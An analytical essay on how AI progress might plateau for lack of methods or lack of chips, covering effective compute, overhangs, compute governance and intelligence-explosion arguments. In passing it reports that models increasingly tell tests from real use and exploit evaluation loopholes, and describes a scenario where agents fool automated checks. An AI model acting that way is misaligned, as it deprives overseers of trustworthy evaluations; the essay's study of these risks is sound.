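# Oversight of AI when progress stalls for lack of ideas and when it stalls for lack of chips

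## Two ways in which AI progress could stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become more capable because their developers have had more computing power each year and have found better ways of using it. Progress could stall because researchers run out of better methods, or because chip makers and power companies can't supply hardware and electricity as fast as developers could use them. Either might lead to a plateau, a period in which the capability of the best AI systems, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks they can do, grows little or not at all. The two kinds of plateau could look much the same from outside, with new models doing hardly more than the old ones. But computing power would pile up unused in the first case and methods in the second, and this difference affects how suddenly the plateau could end. Governments, developers and outside testers planning how to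 oversee AI therefore have reason to ask which plateau they are planning for.

### The inputs to capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithmic advances and data.

Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting on AI models. It comes from specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading chips in its factories, most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on memory from three firms and lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, so output grows only as fast as the slowest supplier allows. Chips also need electricity, and where the grid cannot supply it, they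 sit in warehouses. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Algorithmic progress means developing methods that reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests, including a set of PhD-level science questions.

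Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. It overlaps with methods, since people have to invent the techniques for collecting and filtering it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two. They took a published training recipe and a public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their biggest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of what the largest commercial runs use, so the ratio may not hold at that scale. Still, a good part of the progress credited to better methods may come from better data.

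Money buys the other inputs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they expect $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Training, running and experimenting

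In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection. Researchers then measure the pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers and good conduct. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. Kaplan is chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic.

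Running a trained model is called inference, and every use takes compute. Inference takes more compute when the model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, as newer "reasoning" models do.

Experiments get less public attention, though they use a great deal of hardware. Before a final training run, a developer's researchers test methods at various scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of this spending that goes to the final runs of released models. They put it at 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs could account for a larger share of the computation performed than of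 the spending.

These proportions matter for the two plateaus because most research compute goes into finding out which ideas work. A developer short of chips tests fewer methods, so a shortage of hardware can lead to a shortage of proven ideas. The proportions can also change. A company could move chips that serve customers today to a large training run next month if the new model seemed worth the lost revenue.

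### Effective compute and the two plateaus

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Tripling efficiency on the same chips therefore raises effective compute as much as tripling the chips and keeping the old methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate by other researchers, who analysed hundreds of historical language models, that raw compute grew by seven orders of magnitude in ten years and efficiency by more than four. By that estimate, effective compute grew more than a hundred-billion-fold.

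Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency between twofold and sixfold. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows fifteenfold. It would still grow fivefold a year if methods stopped improving, and threefold if a chip shortage held training compute constant.

On this arithmetic, if one input fails, progress slows but does not stop. A real plateau requires a further problem. Extra compute might stop yielding extra capability under the known methods, or chips might run short while better methods need ever larger machines to show a benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to take the second possibility seriously, since it finds that many past gains depended on scale.

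In a software-limited plateau, chips are available but known methods cannot turn more of them into much more capability. A data centre might have all its chips installed and a working grid connection, yet when its owner trains a model with ten times the compute of the last one, the new model is barely better. The researchers change the recipe and try again, with the same result. Eventually the owner uses most of the chips to serve customers and leaves some idle, because nobody on the staff can name a training run that would justify the electricity. The Plateau story in *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, describes such a plateau, in which AI "runs out of steam, long before it runs out of scale." Developers in the story run short of data, and their AI agents learn to fool the automated checks on their work instead of mastering the tasks. The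 story is set in 2026 and 2027, and its account of 2026 is already out of date.

In a hardware-limited plateau, developers could get more capability from known methods if they had more chips. Suppose a research group has a dozen designs that beat the current model in small trials. Each needs a large cluster of chips for weeks to test whether its advantage survives at full size, but every cluster is busy. The company has ordered more chips, but either the factories are at capacity or the chips have arrived and the substation needed to power them isn't ready. Meanwhile, the researchers keep adding to the backlog of untested designs.

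Some causes of a stall are harder to classify. A data shortage belongs with the software-limited plateau, because a method that learned more from less data would fix it and more chips would not. A collapse in investment could resemble either kind of stall, depending on why investors leave. If they leave because larger models have stopped improving, developers still have chips but no method that can use them well. If they leave because of a financial crisis while the methods are still working, developers cannot pay for the chips their designs need, which is much closer to a hardware shortage.

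### Overhang, control of chips and alignment checks

Whatever builds up during a plateau is called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the case where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software for them, so that a great many systems could exist as soon as the first one does. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a time. A forum post titled *Taboo “compute overhang”* points out that researchers use the term in several different senses, and advises anyone who uses it to define it.

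A hardware overhang is installed compute that a new method could use immediately. A software overhang consists of known but unused methods that could raise capability immediately if developers applied them or if more chips arrived. A mild hardware overhang has already occurred. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* observes that training runs grew more slowly while companies kept building data centres, which left more compute available relative to the size of the runs and made it possible to return quickly to larger ones.

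Compute governance means monitoring, limiting or directing AI development through chips and data centres. It is practical because the chips are physical objects from a few factories, so a government can count and withhold them far more easily than it can track an idea. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Several governments also set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or a check applies. Such limits weaken as methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a ninth of that in two years. The paper concludes that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time or be large from the start.

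Alignment checks are the tests and research that show whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. They take time, and they have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Developers cite this uncertainty as a reason to control the pace of AI progress. Kaplan argues that, because of it, AI systems must not be left to build their own successors without human oversight. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross an agreed limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A plateau would give the people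 who do these checks similar extra time without any agreement, since the model they were studying would remain among the best for longer, though how much longer would depend on what ended the plateau.

### The "progress stalls" scenario for 2030

Official forecasts already include the possibility of a plateau. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and calls all four plausible. One of the three trajectories in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is also slow.

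In the stalled scenario, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that would take a person hours, but they still make things up, lose track of long tasks and need detailed prompting and review. The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Bengio and colleagues list several possible causes of a stall: diminishing returns from larger training runs and more powerful reasoning systems, limited access to compute or other critical inputs, a large fall in investment, or the absence of major algorithmic breakthroughs. They give the same description of 2030 whether the cause is a lack of breakthroughs or a lack of compute.

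Treating the two kinds of stall alike is reasonable enough for forecasting what AI will be able to do. It is less satisfactory for planning oversight, because the same level of capability in 2030 could go with half-used data centres if ideas ran short, or with a backlog of untried designs if chips did.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) gives arguments for and against a stall. On the side of a stall, some evidence suggests that larger models have brought smaller gains than developers expected, and training in reasoning may not carry over well beyond mathematics and coding. Limits on compute and data could arrive early, and the study projects that power supply will begin to constrain the growth of training runs around 2030 if present trends last. New methods might also fail to appear, as in earlier "winters" of AI research. Against a stall, the compute needed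 for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which makes some further innovation likely. Scaling would also probably bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. Both arguments against a stall assume that one input can make up for weakness in another, so they are less convincing if the inputs depend on each other. The study lists as an open question how far new methods rely on continued growth in compute.

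The plateau remains hypothetical. In the OECD scenario, progress levels off soon after 2025, but this did not happen. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, though mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported fast gains in the skills that AI research requires, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Cotra and Denain (2026) had also calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling about seven times faster than in 2022–2025.

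Single inputs have stalled before, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's record as showing little improvement in pretraining from 2023 to late 2025. Capability still rose in those years because of the later stages of training and the new reasoning models, and pretraining then recovered. Overall progress would plateau only if no other input made up for the one that stalled.

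Whether oversight plans should distinguish between the two plateaus depends on three questions. First, what would give warning that a plateau was about to end? The cause might be an unpublished idea in one case and a visible delivery of chips in the other. Second, how much can chip controls achieve if the chips are already installed rather than still on order? Third, how much time would researchers have to check the alignment of existing models, and of the methods that will produce the next ones, before capability jumped again?

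## How chips and ideas combine to produce capability

How chips and ideas combine determines whether more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) describes the combination in two equations and uses them to forecast how a slowdown in compute would affect AI progress.

They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals as they do software tasks for pay, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent would succeed half the time. Agents typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the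 agent works. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

### Capability as a product of methods and compute

The starting point is the equation Y = F(AC), where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the efficiency of the methods. The product AC is called effective compute, and F relates it to capability. F can take almost any shape, but using this equation means assuming that methods and chips affect capability only through their product.

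A separate equation describes how methods improve: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency rises, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experimental compute helps, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only scarce input to new methods, partly because this is plausible and partly to keep the mathematics simple.

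Effective compute is A times C, so its growth rate is the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of C. Capability grows at that rate multiplied by a sensitivity, which is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The paper puts this sensitivity at about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

Dividing both sides of the equation for methods by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β. Better methods make the denominator larger, so if a company used the same amount of compute on experiments every year, its efficiency would grow more and more slowly. Steady growth in A requires steady growth in E. After an adjustment that takes months at recent rates, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. The paper uses an outside estimate of 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI, so each doubling of experimental compute eventually almost doubles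 efficiency.

Suppose a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, A grows in proportion to E, and capability grows in proportion to the total. If the growth rate of compute halves, so that a company that used to quadruple its compute every year now only doubles it, the growth rate of capability also halves. A doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months, so over 28 months a five-hour time horizon grows to 20 hours instead of 80.

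### The evidence and the forecast

The result holds only if the sensitivity stays constant as compute grows. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used much the same methods for every model size in its family, so A hardly changes within a family and any difference in capability should come from C. If the equations are right, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

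A single slope roughly fits the data. It accounts for 91% of the variation in the 30 data points once each combination of model family and benchmark has its own starting level, and 95% after correcting for the fact that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text. But the largest models fall somewhat below the line, and the authors inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They do not consider the test decisive because it covers only two model families.

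The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. If compute kept to its earlier trend, AI systems would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because systems reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins. The delays also grow if each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, and there are hints of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models. With such diminishing returns, the forecast delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

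Progress since then has been faster than the old trend. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend would bring it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Four more doublings from 12 hours would exceed a working month, and even at the old pace they would happen by mid-2028. The comparison is hard to extend, because METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

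Other measures show an acceleration too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which is based on Anthropic's own capability index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3-fold to 3-fold and adds that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems doing AI research. The public can't properly check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

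This casts doubt on the assumption that only compute produces ideas, but it does not test the forecast of a slowdown, because compute growth has not yet slowed. Under the equations, capability can grow twice as fast only if compute does too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI chips have been multiplying 3.3-fold a year. Twice that growth rate would be almost elevenfold a year. Anthropic's own compute may have grown faster than the world's, but if METR is right about the cause, research labour has begun to matter in a way the equations leave out.

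### What happens if one input stops

The two kinds of stall have very different effects in these equations. If new ideas stop but chips keep arriving, A stays constant and capability still grows because C does. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency had been tripling each year, compute was supplying about 60% of the growth in effective compute. Without the efficiency gains, the time horizon would double about every 12 months instead of every 7.

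For a full software-limited plateau, F would also have to go flat, with the sensitivity falling from 0.45 towards zero. Since A and C enter only as a product, neither greater efficiency nor more chips would then raise capability. Capability would grow again only if a new method changed F itself, by making effective compute useful in some new way. The arrival of reasoning models was arguably such a change, since capability at OpenAI rose while its pretraining stood still.

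Suppose the supply of chips stops growing but new ideas keep coming. C then contributes no further growth. Experimental compute is also flat, so the growth of A slows at a rate that depends on β. If β is 1, a fixed stock of experimental chips adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Efficiency that had been tripling annually would roughly double in the first year, then rise by half, then by a third. With a sensitivity of 0.45, the time horizon, which had been more than tripling every year before the shortage, would lengthen by about 40%, then 21%, then 14%.

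If chip growth alone stops, capability keeps growing, but so slowly that after a few years it would be hard to distinguish from a plateau. A halt in ideas alone would not slow progress this much. This difference follows from the assumption that experiments are the only source of new methods. If researchers could find better methods without more compute, a shortage of chips would slow progress much less.

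### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

An appendix to the paper relaxes the assumption by adding human researchers to the equation for methods. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth of its compute halved, capability growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small, but the calculation depends on an assumption about how easily people can replace chips.

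Economists express that answer as the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The higher σ is, the more easily the company can replace one with the other. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, they are used in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

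In a hardware-limited plateau, σ makes a large difference to how much additional researchers can contribute. If a laboratory in which compute and labour begin with equal weight gets a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips, its total research effort rises about thirtyfold when σ is 2, tenfold when σ is 1, and almost twofold when σ is 0.5. In the last case, no number of additional researchers could raise it beyond double, because they would all be waiting for the same machines. The researchers could equally be AI systems, so σ also affects whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems improve AI methods ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

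For years modellers assumed a value for σ between compute and scientists. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it at 1 in its main model, as does the appendix on OpenAI's staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks within AI research as complements, but leaves a full account of experimental compute to later work.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data are 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 of staff numbers, wages, compute and the cost of renting chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and researchers are probably substitutes. Their estimate of σ is 2.58.

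Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. As the best models grow, trials at or near full size take more compute, so a given stock of chips allows fewer of them. By this measure, the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had kept devoting a larger share of their money to experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimate of σ came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, so the natural reading is zero. This would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments to run, whereas the first calculation implied that clever researchers could carry progress through a chip shortage.

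Neither number deserves much confidence. One estimate stayed higher than the other in every check, but the higher one varied a lot. It fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, with a different way of pricing compute. The lower estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. By contrast, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs (cited by Cunningham and colleagues). Assuming a fixed ratio also makes the number of frontier experiments a company can run the same every year, so once the calculation controls for training compute, only staff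 numbers can change the compute-to-labour ratio. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that for this reason the estimate "could be badly wrong."

Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They propose randomised trials in which AI companies give some teams more staff and others more compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that either alone would help little but both together would help a lot, that would suggest that researchers and compute are complements.

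The acceleration at Anthropic also doesn't show whether chips and ideas are complements or substitutes. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the industry's stock of chips was growing rapidly throughout the period, and complements are hard to tell from substitutes until one runs short.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Ideas could also depend on chips for their value. A method might be easy to think of and test but worth little until a developer has enough compute to use it on a large model.

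*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the most detailed evidence for this. It starts from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed for the same result. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some of their effects overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total at small scale stayed below 100.

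To find the rest, they trained models of different sizes with two designs, the LSTM, which was standard for language before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If the trend is extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. A later correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text adds a factor of 3.7 and also matters more at large scale. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

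So part of what looks like a stream of new ideas may be an old idea gaining value as chips accumulate. In the paper's example, a series of Transformers all use the same later refinement, and each is trained with more compute than the last, so only the scale changes. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a plain Transformer.

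The size of the effect is uncertain. The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, fitted equations to historical models and judged scale-dependent gains of this kind negligible. However, compute grew throughout the period, so historical data can't easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Controlled experiments can, which is a reason to give them more weight despite their small size. One figure counts against very slow progress at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about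 2.5-fold a year.

If much of the progress does depend on scale, a halt in new ideas would slow progress less than the 12-month doubling time suggests, because the methods developers already use would keep gaining in value as compute grew. A lack of chips would slow progress more. Developers would lose the gains that existing methods would have brought at larger sizes, and they would also find it harder to recognise new methods, since a design that looks mediocre in a small trial might perform best in a large one.

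### How far the two limits can be separated

It is hard to tell in retrospect whether ideas or chips caused a given change, such as the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. AI systems that do research might explain the fall, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers kept improving their methods. Once they fixed the problem, they applied all those improvements at once, using compute that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to improve on it. If this explanation is right, unused methods and unused chips both contributed to the fall.

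It is more feasible to tell whether ideas or chips are limiting progress at a given moment. A developer can train a model using a known recipe and several times more compute, then check whether the result improves as much as past experience predicts. If it does not, the developer has reached the limit of its methods. This test is easy to run when progress has stalled for lack of ideas, because the chips are already available.

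When progress stalls for lack of chips, a developer builds up a backlog of designs it has not tested. It may believe that these designs need only more chips, then discover when the chips arrive that few of them work.

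## What accumulates when ideas run out, and how such a plateau ends

During a software-limited plateau, the number of chips can keep growing even though nobody knows how to use them to make much more capable AI. Whoever then finds the missing method will have far more hardware to use it on than if it had been found early. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg focused on this point in a talk at a philosophy conference in October 2010, and concluded that the later advanced AI arrives, the more suddenly it is likely to do so.

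### Why late means sharp

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a forecast by several prominent AI researchers and commentators that hardware would keep improving exponentially, making processing power beyond that of the human brain cheap within a few decades. Programmers would then probably develop human-level AI within another two decades, and so before 2060. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post that summarises the talk, adds the premise that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

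Sandberg thought hardware growth was pretty plausible. He found the explosion moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI system and run it fast. He doubted the step from hardware to software, because people can have a powerful machine without knowing how to program intelligence into it. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing. But since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, while AI had not improved nearly as much.

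The talk's explanation was that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and researchers can't move on from an experiment until they have its results. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably not beat a thousand people working for ten.

How quickly AI advances after it first reaches human level depends on whether hardware or software was the last thing missing. If it was hardware, the builders will have needed close to the largest computer they could afford. They will have little capacity left for extra copies, so at first an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as they acquire more machines. If it was software, hardware will have passed the necessary level years earlier. The builders can then run many copies, or a faster or larger version, and the explosion can be sudden. People who are optimistic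 about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate held through a three-year plateau, the stock would end up about 36 times as large as it was at the start.

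Sandberg thought a breakthrough after years of disappointing results would be dangerous. It would catch most societies unprepared, leave little time to make the AI systems docile, and give whoever got there first a large advantage and a motive to compromise on safety. If AI seemed to make little progress apart from an occasional significant advance, it might be important to have institutions ready. Sandberg's examples were researchers who recognise the risk, incentives that limit arms races and the spread of the technology, and perhaps even a deliberate slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

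Sandberg was not hopeful about any of this. Most groups would not see the breakthrough coming, so they would have little reason to pay for extensive protections, and hardly anyone would want slower chips. One alternative was to remove the software limits early, but if that were easy, somebody would already have done it. Another was to speed up research on emulating human brains in computers, which might be limited by hardware rather than software. If neuroscience were the limit instead, emulation would come with the same overhang. The incentive problem has remained since 2010, because in a software-limited plateau the case for expensive precautions looks weakest while the hardware for a jump accumulates.

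### From an idea to a full-scale system

In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg treated the breakthrough as a finished program, ready to copy as soon as it works. But developers have to train today's systems, and a method that does well in small trials can fail on a large cluster. Even a smooth run takes time, and gw mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest ones. Shulman and Sandberg's point about serial experiments also applies to scaling up. If researchers need each result before they can plan the next trial, they must also wait for results as they move from a small model to a large one, so "at once" would mean several months at best.

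The rise from such a plateau can be fairly short, though. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, an AI company without the 100,000-chip clusters of its larger rivals, describes a training recipe that matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese system, with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. Magic then scaled the recipe up tenfold, for about $4 million, and got a model that predicted text better than any publicly available open base model. A frontier training run costs around $500 million, so a large developer could scale the recipe more than a hundredfold beyond Magic's larger run on chips it already has. That would mean repeating Magic's tenfold step about twice, and nobody outside the large companies can say whether the recipe's advantage would last that far.

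A new idea may also help more if it comes after chips have accumulated, because many methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that discovered such a method after a long plateau could get the larger gain immediately.

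The same effect could slow down what comes next. Once the developer is using its spare chips, later ideas have to succeed on a nearly constant stock. Davidson uses r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, to measure whether progress can feed on itself. If r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next and a software intelligence explosion follows. If r is below 1, diminishing returns cause progress to fizzle out. An estimate of r from years when training runs were growing is too high, because some of the efficiency gains came from that growth.

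Davidson thinks the error is small, guessing that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods. Suppose a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations performs as well as the 2025 methods would have with 10²⁶, an apparent gain of about 3.3-fold. With only the 10²⁵ operations that the company used in 2025, the new methods might match the old ones at 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. These numbers are also invented. Only the companies have the real ones, and without those it is hard to say whether the jump at the end of a plateau would level off once the spare chips were in use or keep going.

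Training also reduces the difference between early and late AI. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that in the hardware-limited case the builders could run little more than one copy, but training a model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and running the model takes about two. The computation that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 30 trillion. A copy writing 100 tokens a second would produce fewer than a billion in 100 days. So if training took 100 days, the same chips could afterwards run about 35,000 copies. The real number would be lower, since chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even a developer short of hardware could have thousands of copies as soon as training ended. Training therefore creates an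 overhang in either case, and a software-limited plateau would enlarge it.

### Idle chips and busy chips

In 2010 hardware improved whether or not AI did, because people wanted better phones, games and servers. Today AI companies and their cloud suppliers buy enormous numbers of chips specifically for AI. If models stopped improving, these companies would keep buying chips only as long as customers paid enough for the existing models. If the plateau scared off investors, the overhang would grow more slowly, and after some years the older chips would start to wear out.

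If customers keep paying, chips will keep arriving, but most will be in use. A developer with a promising new method would have to move chips off paid work, which takes weeks or months, far less time than building a new data centre. The developer would also need some confidence in the method before switching, which is another reason to expect a few intermediate trials.

Chips already assigned to research are easier to move. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of research compute spending. A company with the same proportions could in principle make its next run about ten times larger, without buying more compute, by stopping all its other experiments. But its researchers use those experiments to find out what to put into the run, and they would have to do without them in the meantime.

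### OpenAI's pretraining record

The closest real case is OpenAI's pretraining from 2023 to early 2026. Pachocki published the company's figures in November 2026 and argued that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

The published measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. To calculate it, the tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

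OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40%. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. That ratio depends on the choice of lines, and METR puts the range at roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

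Most of the slow decline in loss came at the beginning, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In that range, a model gives the right token about a 50% chance.

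The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that explanation but mentions another possible distortion, which is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and without a correction the models after the change would look worse than they were. This would exaggerate the flat stretch but would not alone explain the later fall. The choice of test could partly explain the fall, since a base model trained on more code would improve more on OpenAI's codebase than on other text.

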